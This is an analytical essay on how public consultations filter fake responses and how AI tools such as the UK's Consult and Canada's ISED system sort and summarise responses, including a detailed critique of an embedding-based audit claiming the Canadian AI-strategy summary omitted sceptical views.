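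Researchers in Ontario had to remove fake responses from a survey of patients and carers after a $5 gift card offer attracted bots. *Patient and caregiver use of patient portal features in primary care* explains that they classed a response as a "confirmed bot" if it took less than five minutes, contained a language other than English or French, or included an implausible comment. These rules probably caught many fakes, but they would also have removed a real carer's response if it included a sentence in Punjabi. *Battling the Bots and Defending Against Fraudulent Responses*, about a survey of people with long COVID, describes screening for suspicious names and email addresses, which could exclude real respondents whose names the reviewer finds strange.

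A filter can be accurate overall and still wrongly remove many of one group's responses. Suppose the clinic consultation had attracted 3,000 fake responses and 1,000 genuine ones, and the council's filter removed 2,970 of the fake responses and 40 of the genuine ones. It would have sorted 98% of all responses correctly. But if 30 of those 40 came from the 60 people who say the council has already decided, perhaps because they wrote a single angry line, the filter would have removed half of that group's responses. The group would make up 3% of the remaining responses instead of 6%.

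People resent being mistaken for bots. E-cigarette users protested under the hashtag #NotABot after a report that bots were promoting vaping in the United States, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*. Some of their posts contained conspiracy theories and threats, which may have made it harder to persuade officials that the other protesters were sincere.

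A council could reduce the damage by keeping doubtful responses in a separate group, as the Ontario researchers did with "potential bots", and having someone read them. It could also publish its results with and without these responses, and let an independent auditor see the technical data it can't make public. Stricter filters alone are unlikely to be enough, because the people who send fakes adapt. *Equitable spam detection* reports that inauthentic respondents learned to get past both an automated check and a screening question.

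### Answering the reason, whoever sends it

A consulting body can avoid many of these problems if it commits to answering people's reasons instead of counting responses. It answers each objection once, however many people copy it, and answers sound objections regardless of who sends them. The 90,835 discarded vaping responses contained no written reasons, so they could distort the percentages but gave officials nothing to answer. The genuine opponents did give reasons, chiefly that vapes help people stop smoking and that the government should enforce existing rules better, and the department's report recorded both.

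The same approach helps with abusive responses. If a resident writes that no bus reaches the clinic on Sundays and threatens the planner, the council can report the threat to the police and still check the timetable. Staff also deserve protection, so the council might have one person remove the threats before passing on the rest of the letter.

Some objections give a reason that a public body must not act on. A man in Beverly, Massachusetts, which is 83% white, complained that his town would "look like Chelsea", where 62% of people are Latino, and asked whether a proposed building could exclude tenants who receive federal rent assistance. Gutmann and Thompson's standard rules out this objection, because the people he wanted to exclude could not accept it as a reason between equals. Nearly 11% of commenters cited "neighbourhood character" against a project. This can be a polite way of making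 the same objection, but Einstein and colleagues found that most such comments made no explicit link to race. A board could ask these speakers what exactly would change, and discuss any specific concern they name, such as the height of the roof.

Bad faith is harder to deal with because an insincere objector can raise a real problem. A neighbour who cares only about the view from her house may point out a drainage fault that needs fixing. But studying each problem takes time, and a housing lawyer told the Massachusetts researchers that the power to delay a development is the power to kill it. A board therefore needs a deadline for raising objections, with exceptions for facts that nobody could have known earlier.

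The UK government departed from this approach for the tobacco industry. It asked everyone who responded to the vaping consultation to declare any links to the industry, and 307 did. The department summarised their views but did not consider them when making its decisions, citing a World Health Organization treaty that requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests. TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK* notes that other consultations have done the same.

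The exclusion may have made little difference in this case. Of the industry-linked respondents who answered the question, 64% supported restrictions on disposable vapes, and many of their suggestions, such as licensing shops, also came from other people. The industry's history of misleading governments is a good reason to distrust its evidence, but a weaker reason to ignore an argument that officials can check for themselves. For example, if only a cigarette company noticed that a clause contradicted another law, officials would still need to correct the contradiction.

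### Where reasons are not enough

Officials can judge an argument without knowing who made it, but they often can't judge testimony this way. A council can check its own records to see whether "the attendance figures leave out patients who arrive late", but a story such as "the receptionist laughed at my mother" is evidence only if the people in it are real. A language model can write 500 such stories overnight, and an official who can't verify any of them may stop believing the true ones.

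The advice to ignore numbers also favours people who are good at giving reasons. One man in Foxborough, Massachusetts, opposed a development by commissioning his own traffic study, which typically costs thousands of dollars. Tenants who can't afford a consultant may have only their numbers. If 300 of them sign the same letter and the board counts it as one objection, they lose most of their influence. Arnstein would consider this a poor way to protect the have-nots.

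Sometimes the objection is that a decision would harm many people. Closing a clinic that 2,000 people can't do without is different from closing one that only 20 need that badly, even if they would all give the same reason for objecting. To answer this objection, the council needs to know how many people would be harmed. The number of letters is a poor measure of this, since it includes people who signed because a friend asked them to and leaves out patients who were too ill to write. The council would do better to count the patients in its appointment records and ask a random sample of them how they would reach the new site. It can use the letters to decide what else to ask.

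## How officials and AI tools turn responses into a summary

Before a council can answer an objection, somebody has to find it among the responses. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe how UK government teams usually do this by hand. Analysts read some of the responses, list the themes they find, and train a team to use the list. The team then reads every response and assigns it to one or more themes, and someone counts how often each theme comes up.

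This method can lose objections even when no AI is used. If an official draws up the themes for the clinic consultation from a random sample of 50 of its 1,000 responses, there is about a 21% chance that none of the 50 mentions the Sunday bus. If none does, the bus gets no theme of its own, and colleagues who later see it in other responses will probably file it under "transport".

Analysts also disagree and make mistakes. *Consult*, a public record by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about its AI tool for consultations, describes a test on a past consultation. Two policy advisers who had worked on that consultation each labelled 600 answers. They chose exactly the same themes only 62% of the time and made procedural errors, such as skipping an answer, in 29 of 1,200 cases. An AI tool could therefore miss some objections and still do no worse than officials.

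### Removing copies and off-topic answers

Analysts first clean the data by removing duplicates, fake responses and personal details, and decide what to do with campaign letters. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which reviewed the water industry in England and Wales, received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns. It merged campaign answers with the others where the questions matched, and reported the rest separately. Its experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups one by one. Its staff used the government's AI tool to help find themes in the written answers to the standard questionnaire. The commission divided the work by format, so organisations able to write a long paper got a closer reading than residents who filled in the form.

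Next, analysts set aside answers that do not address the question. If the council asks what services the new clinic should offer, an analyst may discard "you've already decided" as off topic. In DSIT's test, the AI tool's relevance labels matched a senior adviser's in roughly 95% of cases, and the tool kept more answers of doubtful relevance than the two policy advisers did. DSIT prefers this because discarding a relevant answer does more harm than keeping an irrelevant one.

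The Independent Water Commission's results show why awkward answers are worth keeping. The commission asked people to choose the outcome that mattered most to them from a list that did not mention who should own the water companies. Of those who answered, 17% chose "other", and nationalisation was the most common theme in the 361 written explanations. The commission listed it first, although a strict analyst could have discarded these answers because nationalisation is a way of running the industry, not an outcome.

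Analysts may also remove comments because they doubt the writer's motives. For *Disentangling Threads*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people with qualitative research experience about how they would analyse a Reddit discussion of American schools. Participants were generally wary of cynical language, and some screened out comments that seemed to be in bad faith, though the quotations on both points come from one person. Another did not want to read proposals made "with emotion, with no actual basis". Most participants were aged 18 to 24, none took part as a government analyst, and Reddit probably attracts more trolls than a council consultation does. But the same habit would do serious damage in the clinic consultation, because people who say that the council has already decided are bound to sound cynical. An analyst who removed cynical comments to improve the data would remove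 the evidence of distrust. That would be the analyst's own choice, but an official could easily write the same rule into an AI tool's instructions.

### Choosing the themes

The government's tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for AI, a team of engineers within DSIT. The version DSIT described in May 2025 used GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The model first labels each answer as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then lists the themes in batches of answers, merges similar themes, and rewords any that take a side to make them neutral.

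Consult draws its themes from every answer instead of a sample, so it is less likely than a hurried official to overlook comments about the Sunday bus at the start. But the mention of the bus can still be lost when themes are merged, for example into one called "accessibility".

The rewording step obscures distrust more than it obscures dissent. It might turn a theme such as "the attendance figures are wrong" into "attendance data". This loses little if the writer opposes the closure, because the tool has recorded her disagreement separately and an official can combine the two. But someone who says that the council has already decided has neither agreed nor disagreed with the closure. A neutral theme such as "consultation process" would group the 60 distrustful respondents with anyone who found the questionnaire easy to use.

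Officials then decide which themes to keep. Consult's first live test was on a Scottish Government consultation in the winter of 2024–25 about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. For each question, the tool produced a long list of themes and a shorter one. The government's policy team then added, split and combined themes, and kept some rarer ones that it thought important, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. For example, the team replaced one theme about all legally protected characteristics with a separate theme for each.

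The officials found this exhausting and later felt that they had changed too much. Makinson and colleagues report that a second look at answers fitting none of the final themes often showed that the tool's long list had covered them, but the officials had dropped the relevant themes.

Even an automated process leaves such choices to people. Leam (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, reports a comparison by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle of the University of Cambridge, who analysed 63 United Nations documents about AI in four ways:

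- Five experts read the documents by hand. They noticed unstated assumptions and relationships that the models missed.
- A statistical program looked for words that tend to occur together. It was cheap, but it produced 14 rough topics with no quotations to support them.
- Analysts worked with a customised version of ChatGPT, following a written procedure. It produced 713 detailed labels, each with a quotation, from which the analysts built 12 themes.
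- A script sent each document to a GPT model with fixed instructions. It produced 473 labels and 57 overlapping themes, which two more rounds of merging reduced to nine.

The researchers decided which themes would exist by writing the criteria for merging 57 themes into nine, even though the script looked the most automatic of the four methods. Turobov and Coyle recommend the ChatGPT method, in which analysts develop the themes themselves. The comparison used UN documents, which are longer and calmer than letters to a council, so it can't show which method is best at catching angry objections.

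### Assigning responses to themes

The Scottish consultation had six open questions and drew 2,207 responses. Once the officials had agreed the themes, Consult assigned each answer to one or more of them. Six officials then checked every answer on a screen that showed the tool's choices already ticked, and corrected any they thought wrong.

The Incubator measured how well the tool matched the officials with an F1 score, which falls when the tool assigns a wrong theme and also when it misses a right one. The score combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the tool's themes that the official also chose, and recall is the share of the official's themes that the tool found. The formula is:

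F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose an official files the letter from the daughter who takes her mother to the clinic under "transport", "reception staff" and "attendance figures", and the tool finds only the first two. For this letter, the tool's precision is 100%, its recall is 67%, and its F1 score is 0.8.

Consult averaged 0.76 across all the answers, and officials left its choices unchanged for 60% of them. The daughter's letter would therefore score above the Scottish average, even though the tool missed the only theme that challenges the council's case for closing the clinic.

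The UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reported that the tool and officials produced "nearly identical results", mainly because they ranked the themes in much the same order of frequency. On average, the two rankings of a theme differed by about one place or less, but on four of the six questions one theme differed by four or five places. On another question, the two most common themes swapped places. The tool counted 318 answers for one and 277 for the other, whereas officials counted 250 and 329.

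The officials' corrections are more informative about lost objections. They added a theme 1,671 times and removed one 763 times, so the tool missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. They also used the label "other" 793 times, compared with the tool's 47. Some of these answers made a point that the list did not cover. In other cases the officials wanted somewhere to put negative answers, perhaps because the themes had neutral names. In about a third of the cases where they added "other", they removed "no reason given", so they often saw a reason, or at least a complaint, in answers the tool had labelled as having none. An objection filed under "other" still counts in the total, but the chart of themes doesn't show what it was.

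### A high score with a whole group missing

Suppose that each of the 1,000 responses in the clinic consultation has one correct theme, and that a tool assigns 940 correctly but misfiles all 60 distrustful responses under "opposition".

| Theme | Correct number | Tool's number | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support with conditions | 620 | 620 | 100% | 100% |
| Opposition | 290 | 350 | 83% | 100% |
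| Distrust | 60 | 0 | none assigned | 0% |
| No Sunday bus | 30 | 30 | 100% | 100% |

The 940 correct responses score 1 and the other 60 score 0, so the average F1 is 0.94. This is far better than the tool's result in Scotland, yet the summary would contain no distrust and would overstate opposition by 60 responses. If the council calculated F1 for each theme and weighted the four themes equally, the average would fall to 0.73.

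Comparing the order of the themes would not reveal much either. Distrust would fall from third to fourth, swapping places with the bus, and no theme would move more than one place. Makinson and colleagues defend this kind of comparison by arguing that policymakers usually need to know the main themes more than the exact counts. That is reasonable if policymakers want a general picture of opinion, but the comparison gives little weight to rare points such as the missing bus.

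### Later tests and wider use

The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the AI tool Consult sorted the responses for the water commission in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other.

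The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test on a Department for Work and Pensions consultation about disability benefits and employment support. 125 reviewers checked 87,738 answers to 17 questions. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, while agreement between pairs of reviewers scored 0.710. The Incubator concludes that the tool assigns themes at least as well as people do.

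This comparison favours the tool, because all the reviewers started from its choices and edited them. If two reviewers each change the tool's themes for a different 20 of 100 answers, each still agrees with the tool on 80, but they agree with each other on only 60. Officials also revised the themes after the reviewers were compared with each other but before they were compared with Consult, which may have made the second task easier. In DSIT's earlier test, Consult matched a senior adviser's labels 62% of the time, while the two policy advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time. That result may be out of date, because models have improved greatly since GPT-4o.

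The benefits test found no difference in Consult's accuracy between people who said they had a disability or health condition and people who said they did not. The test is less useful for assessing how Consult handles rare views, because the Incubator for AI left out themes that covered less than 5% of answers when it compared the order of themes. In the clinic example, that rule would exclude the bus theme. If the council ranked the other three themes, distrust would come last whether it had 60 responses or none, so comparing the order would show no change.

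Government use of Consult is growing quickly. According to the UK government's plan for digital services, the tool has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. The government intends to offer it to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. Demand already exceeded capacity in July 2026, when the government invited officials to join a waiting list (UK government, *Consult*, 2026).

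In Scotland, officials checking the tool's work read every answer, taking a median of 23 seconds. The answers that took them 30 to 40 seconds averaged 68 words, about the length of the daughter's letter. That is enough time to tick "transport", but not to consider how the clinic records patients who arrive late. As use of the tool grows, officials will check a smaller share of its work. The UK government said in May 2025 that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reading every response, although they would still review the themes and could search the answers.

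Checking a random sample would catch an error repeated across many responses much more reliably than an error in just one. If the council checked 100 of its 1,000 responses at random, it would expect to find about six of the 60 misfiled distrustful ones, enough to notice a pattern. But there would be a 90% chance that the sample would miss the daughter's letter.

### Four models and 1,260 comments

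A different model might have sorted the same responses differently. Najera, Moon and colleagues (*When Models Disagree*, 2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal food aid for people on low incomes. In a sample of 150 comments, each model matched a human reader's labels of support or opposition 93% to 96% of the time.

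The models' answers differed far more on people's reasons. When the researchers let each model describe a comment's main argument in its own words, all four gave the same theme for only 18 comments, or 1.4%. For 78%, they gave three or four different themes. One convenience store worker objected that, under the rule, fresh food would spoil in her shop before anyone bought it. One model labeled this "inventory waste", another "small store burden", and the other two "small business impact". All three labels are fair, but they could lead officials to different remedies. An official who reads about waste might lower the minimum stock of fresh food, while one who reads about small businesses might offer them a grant.

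The researchers then made the models choose from 17 categories that nutrition experts had drawn up. All four now agreed on 29.9% of the comments. Najera and colleagues argue that the fixed list hid disagreement without resolving it, because a comment can make three arguments even if a model puts it in one category. Consult should have less of this problem because it can assign several themes to one answer. Still, the study shows that a model can identify who opposes a plan very accurately but be unreliable about their reasons, which a council needs to know if it owes them a reasoned reply.

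### Writing and approving the report

In the process DSIT describes, the model sorts the answers and produces charts, and officials then write the summary report. They can count an objection correctly and still leave it out of the text. The UK government's *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* says that its summary does not reflect every point, although officials and AI tools had reviewed every response.

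Officials can also soften or remove an objection as they edit, without lying or using the AI tool. An analyst at the clinic's council might write that "60 people said the council had already made its decision". Her manager might change this to "some respondents had concerns about the process", which is true but leaves out the accusation. A communications officer might then cut the sentence because it seems vague.

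The council gives final approval to a report that contains complaints about the council. Even if the analysis is more accurate, officials can still leave those complaints out, as Rotherham's officers left out the figures on closure.

A consulting body can also make up for some weaknesses in the analysis by listening to people directly. In Scotland, beauticians and others who were not health professionals stood to lose most from the new rules, and officials had heard less from them while drafting the proposals. In February 2025, the Scottish Government held two meetings with 71 of them, where they could explain how the rules would affect their businesses without anyone first reducing their objections to a theme.

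### What people think of AI reading their responses

*How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports on 18 discussions that Nesta, a British research foundation, held in May and June 2025 with the Incubator's cooperation. The 144 participants watched videos about Consult, discussed it in small groups and voted. The government's use of it was viewed positively by 60% and negatively by 18%. Fewer were comfortable with the risks (42%), and 34% were uncomfortable. When asked to pick up to three safeguards, 85% included human oversight.

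Many participants doubted that AI could understand regional slang, sarcasm or emotional language. The developers replied that their tests cover a wide range of consultations and are meant to ensure that the tool can handle such language. An F1 score averaged over all answers cannot show whether it does, because a tool could misread every sarcastic answer and still score well if few answers were sarcastic. Some participants also feared that people would be less willing to respond if they knew that AI would read their answers. Nesta recommends telling people anyway and monitoring how many respond, and who. Its participants had agreed to spend an afternoon discussing a government tool in return for payment, so they probably included few of the most distrustful people.

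AI can also help residents read one another's comments. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*, Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) gave 72 residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle a tool that summarised what people had said at council meetings and linked each claim to the original comment. The share who agreed that their voice was heard in local decisions rose from 28% before using the tool to 46% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so taking part in a study about local politics may itself have changed some answers.

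The councils had done nothing new in the meantime. Residents apparently felt more heard because they had seen other people raise their concerns. They were hardly more likely to think that speakers could influence the council (51%, up from 49%). Ten participants had reservations about AI, including political bias and the loss of human contact. Fourteen wanted a future tool to tell them what the council had decided and whether it had acted on what people said.

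## What the summary of Canada's AI consultation left out

The UK government's tests of Consult measured only how well an AI tool sorts responses. Sachit Mahajan, a researcher at ETH Zurich, tried to measure how much of what people wrote in Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy reached the summary report. He could do so because the Canadian government had published both the report and the responses.

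### The consultation and its report

In October 2025, more than 11,300 participants gave the federal department ISED over 64,600 answers to 26 questions on eight topics, from research talent to national security. About 83% answered as individuals. Only 1,860 named the sector they worked in, and 35% of that group came from information technology.

Many of the questions were worded as if Canada should use more AI. One was about what support would make Canadian AI companies "own the podium", and another was about how Canada could build public trust in AI while addressing its risks. People who thought AI did not deserve their trust could say so only in answer to a question about how to increase trust.

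ISED first ran the answers through SimpleSurvey, a commercial tool that picks out keywords and sentiment. It then built its own system from four large language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the answers and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Staff checked the work at several stages, and ISED reports that the system put at least 90% of responses in the right category. Outside researchers advised on the method, including the search for "meaningful minority opinions". The report includes some of the system's text word for word and some in paraphrase.

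ISED called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". Blair Attard-Frost objected in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that the department had not disclosed its prompts, its criteria for sorting answers or how its reviewers checked them. Without those details, the 90% figure is hard to interpret. If it applied to all 64,600 answers, up to 6,460 could be in the wrong category. Those answers might come disproportionately from one kind of respondent, like the 60 distrustful responses in the clinic example.

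The report came out on 2 February 2026, and the open-data record from ISED (2026) gives the same date for the responses. The report covers each topic in a short passage without figures. The passage on safe AI and public trust has six sentences. The first three call for transparency, certification, audits and oversight bodies. The fourth lists concerns such as bias and job losses, and the fifth recommends public education. According to the last, many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and demanded strict regulation and penalties.

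### How the audit works

Mahajan audited two of the eight topics, one covering education and skills and the other safe AI and public trust. He joined each person's answers on a topic into one text, then removed texts that were in French, near-duplicates, off-topic or shorter than five words. A text that said only "You've already decided" would have been removed. The filtering left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust. He describes these as 5,253 respondents, but 2,392 people are in both groups, so the audit covers 2,861 people, about a quarter of those who took part.

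Mahajan then used an AI model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Mahajan also made an embedding for each of the six sentences in the official summary of each topic.

Next, a clustering program grouped similar responses into nine clusters for education and seven for trust. A language model then read the ten responses nearest each cluster's centre and named the cluster.

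Mahajan then gave every response a coverage score, which measures how closely the nearest summary sentence matches it:

c(i) = maxⱼ cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

eᵢ is the embedding of response i, and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. If a response has cosine similarities of 0.31, 0.44, 0.52, 0.28, 0.40 and 0.35 to the six summary sentences, its coverage is 0.52, the highest of the six.

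He classed a response as "excluded" if its coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average for its topic. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their average.) The cut-off was about 0.39 for education and 0.42 for trust.

Finally, he compared the official summary with six responses drawn at random, treating them as the summary and recalculating everyone's coverage. He repeated this 2,000 times for each topic.

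### What he found

Six responses picked at random usually matched the whole set of responses better than the six sentences ISED published in its official summary. For education, average coverage was 0.514 under the official summary and 0.565 under the random draws, a shortfall of 9.1%. For trust, it was 0.533 under the summary and 0.579 under the random draws, a shortfall of 8.0%.

Mahajan classed 16.9% of responses in the education cluster and 15.3% of those in the trust cluster as excluded.

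| Topic | Cluster | Responses | Below the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
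| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that the summaries left out dissenting and sceptical people in particular, and produced a "manufactured consensus".

### Headline rates and random draws

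The overall exclusion rates are weak evidence for this, because they follow largely from Mahajan's choice of cut-off, one standard deviation below the average. In a normal distribution, about 16% of values fall below that point, which is close to his rates of 16.9% and 15.3%. If ISED had written a much better summary that raised everyone's coverage by 0.2, the cut-off would also have risen by 0.2, and the same people would have counted as excluded.

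The comparison with random draws avoids this problem, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Mahajan reports a probability below one in 1,000 that a random draw would do as badly as the official summary, but by his own figures the official scores are only about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random results follow a bell curve, about 17 draws in 1,000 would score that low.

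He also used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match another. The official sentences were further from the responses than the average random draw was, but by only 1.6 standard deviations for education and 0.8 for trust. On trust, roughly one random draw in five would have been at least as far away.

The random draws also had an advantage because they consisted of respondents' own writing, often several answers joined together, whereas each official sentence is a single line of government prose. Embeddings can reflect style and length as well as meaning, so part of the shortfall may come from how officials write. Mahajan lists a test in which the summary would have been rewritten to remove the effect of style, but he reports no result.

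### Which critics the summary missed

The concentration of low scores in a few clusters is much stronger evidence. On trust, the clusters labelled "distrust" and "rejection" contain 19% of all responses but about 65% of the responses below the cut-off. On education, the "critique" and "opposition" clusters contain 22% of all responses and about 69% of those below the cut-off. The order of the clusters stayed the same when Mahajan moved the cut-off to 0.5 or 2 standard deviations.

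He also repeated the analysis with two other embedding models, and the same clusters did worst. The results for individuals varied more. The models classified between 86% and 91% of people the same way, partly because most people are above the cut-off under any model. If each model excludes about 16% of people, only about 57% to 72% of those excluded by one are also excluded by another. The method is therefore better for finding neglected groups than for determining whether the summary covered a particular person's response.

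Even when applied to groups, "dissenters" is too broad a term for who scored badly. Only two of the 304 responses in the cluster on scepticism towards AI in education were below the cut-off. On trust, at most ten of the 415 responses in the cluster "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness" were below it, based on subtracting the other clusters from the total. That is unsurprising, because the summary's last sentence on trust mentions strong scepticism.

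Mahajan describes the 193 responses in the worst-covered cluster as expressing distrust of the institutions that govern AI and doubt that technology companies can be held to account. The official passage recommends audits, certification and oversight bodies, but does not mention that some people would not trust the overseers. If Mahajan's description is right, a minister who read the passage would learn that many people disliked generative AI, but not that some doubted the government's ability to control it.

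The cluster on transparency and regulation makes this reading less certain. Half of its responses were below the cut-off, although the official passage opens with the statement that trust depends on "transparency, accountability and robust governance". A model produced the cluster's label from ten of its 251 responses, so the label may describe the rest badly. Or these responses may have scored low because of their length or vocabulary, in which case the same could be true of the distrustful ones. Reading the 193 and the 251 responses, which are public, could show which explanation is right, but Mahajan quotes none of them in his main text.

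### What similarity can't show

Mahajan acknowledges that a low coverage score does not prove that the summary left a view out. In his example, a respondent writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession, and the summary mentions "concerns about job displacement". The two are only moderately similar, but the summary arguably covers the point in more general terms. He therefore treats a low score as a reason to investigate, although in his abstract he describes participants with low scores as "effectively excluded".

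A high score can mislead too, because a response can be close to a sentence it contradicts. The official passage on education calls for AI education in schools. A parent who wrote "keep AI out of our schools" might score well against that sentence because both concern AI and schools. This could explain why the sceptics about AI in education appear so well covered. Mahajan found a possible case. The passage reports that respondents emphasised critical thinking over narrow technical training, but the people whose responses were nearest to that sentence wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training in AI. He classes the official sentence as a reversal of their position, though it looks more like a weaker version of it. Either way, the score did not reflect the difference.

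The audit also compared each response with only six sentences of a much longer report. Elsewhere in the report, ISED wrote that "skepticism runs deep" about scaling up AI companies and that many people feared an AI bubble. It described respondents overall as divided between optimism and scepticism, and listed a lack of regulation and accountability among their main concerns. Some people below the cut-off might have recognised their views in those passages.

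To get around the limits of measuring similarity, Mahajan extracted key phrases from the responses and the summaries. About 77% of the phrases in the education summary appeared in the responses, but only 13% of the respondents' phrases appeared in the summary. For the trust summary, the figures were 83% and 18%. He considers this imbalance "inconsistent with good-faith compression" because a fair summary would have roughly equal percentages.

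That can't be right for a summary this short, because he had 2,272 phrases from the education responses and only 30 from the summary. If each summary phrase had matched exactly one of the respondents' phrases, the summary would have covered 1.3% of them. It reached 13% only because one summary phrase could match many of theirs. If ISED had built its six sentences entirely from respondents' own phrases, the summary would have scored 100% on the first measure but still low on the second. The imbalance is therefore mostly a result of the summary's length.

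For each topic, a language model compared the wording of 20 concepts that appeared in both the responses and the summary. It classed 15 as intact in the summary. It classed the other five education concepts as softened. For trust, it classed four as softened and one as made more abstract. Mahajan reports that the softened concepts mostly concerned urgency, opposition and risk. The numbers are small, and although the model's results were fairly consistent over five runs, it could have made the same mistake each time. The model also found that the education passage included the case for workforce skills but left out the case against educational technology, which agrees with the cluster results.

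### Short, unusual and assertive responses

Mahajan also asked whether the way people write affects their coverage. After he adjusted for other features of the text, the shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Responses far from the centre of their cluster, which he calls semantically isolated, scored 0.010 lower on education and 0.006 lower on trust. In a separate regression, isolation was the strongest predictor of low coverage.

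Some of this result follows almost automatically from the method. He calculated both isolation and coverage from the same embeddings, and a response unlike most others is also likely to be unlike six sentences about what most people wrote. He also controlled for the features he was testing, which is odd. For instance, he held the number of words constant when estimating the effect of being short. The exact sizes of these effects therefore mean little, though brief and unusual responses were plausibly covered less well.

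An unusual response that adds nothing useful may deserve its low score, but an audit based on similarity would treat the report about the missing Sunday bus the same way, because that report would also look unusual.

Mahajan's discussion of tone contradicts his results. He writes that people who use "direct rather than hedged language" get lower coverage, but assertive responses scored 0.023 higher on education and 0.025 higher on trust. Hedged responses, with words like "perhaps" and "might", also scored higher, but by less (0.003 and 0.014). His measure of assertiveness counts words such as "must", "requires" and "essential", which are common in policy documents. It would pick up "the council must publish its attendance data" and probably miss "you should be ashamed". The result fits Young's concern that people who write like officials have an advantage, but it does not show that anger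 lowers coverage.

Mahajan cites research linking such features of writing to education and social position, but he had no demographic data to test the link in Canada.

Of the people who responded on both topics, 154 were below the cut-off both times. If the two results were unrelated, there would have been about 54. Mahajan suggests that some citizens may be "structurally invisible" to AI summaries because of how they write. A simpler explanation is that someone who rejects AI altogether will reject it in both schools and government, so if the summaries omit this view, they will leave her out on both topics.

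### Was it the AI?

Mahajan attributes the gap to "a structural property of neural summarization", meaning that AI systems favour common, coherent views over scattered ones. His audit can't establish this, because he did not compare ISED's report with a human-written summary of the same responses. Officials limited to six sentences might have left out the same people, or more of them.

He also audited a text that staff and language models had produced together, without seeing the intermediate stages. The models might have given the distrustful responses their own theme, which an editor then cut, or an editor might have added the sentence about strong scepticism to a draft that lacked it. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the report's main points echoed much of what the prime minister and the AI minister had already advocated. The similarity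 could come from the questions, the respondents, the editors or the models.

In a better test, several teams of officials and several AI systems would each summarize the same responses in six sentences, and readers would judge which views were missing without knowing who or what wrote each summary. Until someone does this, the audit is evidence about one report, not about AI summaries in general.

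### Experts who disagreed

Critics had noticed a false appearance of agreement in a different part of the report before Mahajan's audit. The 28 experts on the government's AI task force had written 32 reports. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Michael Geist gave all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity, asked for the main themes and disagreements, and compared the results with ISED's summary of them.

Some of the experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI and put Canadian companies at a disadvantage. Geist found that the official summary presented trust as an aim on which everyone agreed. He also thought it had toned down the experts' warnings that Canada was moving too slowly and that government was partly to blame. ISED did mention outdated computer systems and "risk-averse purchasing" in government, but in a much calmer tone.

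Geist's comparison also has a weakness. He asked his AI tools to look for disagreements, so they were bound to report more of them than a system whose instructions may not have mentioned them. His finding also concerns a very different group from Mahajan's. The task force included company founders, investors and professors, and some of the omitted warnings were against regulation. If both critics are right, the report played down objections from well-connected people who wanted faster adoption as well as from members of the public who wanted no adoption at all.

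### Counting words

Neither critique shows how common each view was among the respondents, and the report itself gave no numbers. Reporters at the Canadian technology news site BetaKit tried to supply some in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* by searching all the submissions for lists of keywords. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Environmental harms came up in 27% and productivity in 21%.

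These figures suggest that the concerns were far from marginal, but they measure the words people used rather than their opinions. A business owner who complained that ethics rules were holding her back would count towards the harms because she used the word "ethics". The questions probably raised the count too, since one was about how to keep Canadian research "ethically grounded". As in any consultation, the figures also describe only the people who responded.

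When BetaKit asked the minister's office how its AI system had weighted the responses, a spokesperson referred it to the published summary and data, neither of which explains the weighting. Carole Piovesan, a lawyer who had taken part in an earlier federal consultation, was less troubled by the lack of detail and told BetaKit that such reports are meant to give "a flavour" of the discussion. That may be enough for a general impression, but not for finding out whether a particular objection reached the minister.

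### What anyone can check by reading

Scassa found a loss of content that readers can see without using software. Calls for strict regulation appear throughout the body of the report, but according to her, the conclusion mentions only "regulatory clarity" and streamlined frameworks. She slightly overstates the case, because the conclusion also includes strict liability laws under the heading of security. Still, it omits both the demand for strict regulation of generative AI and the penalties.

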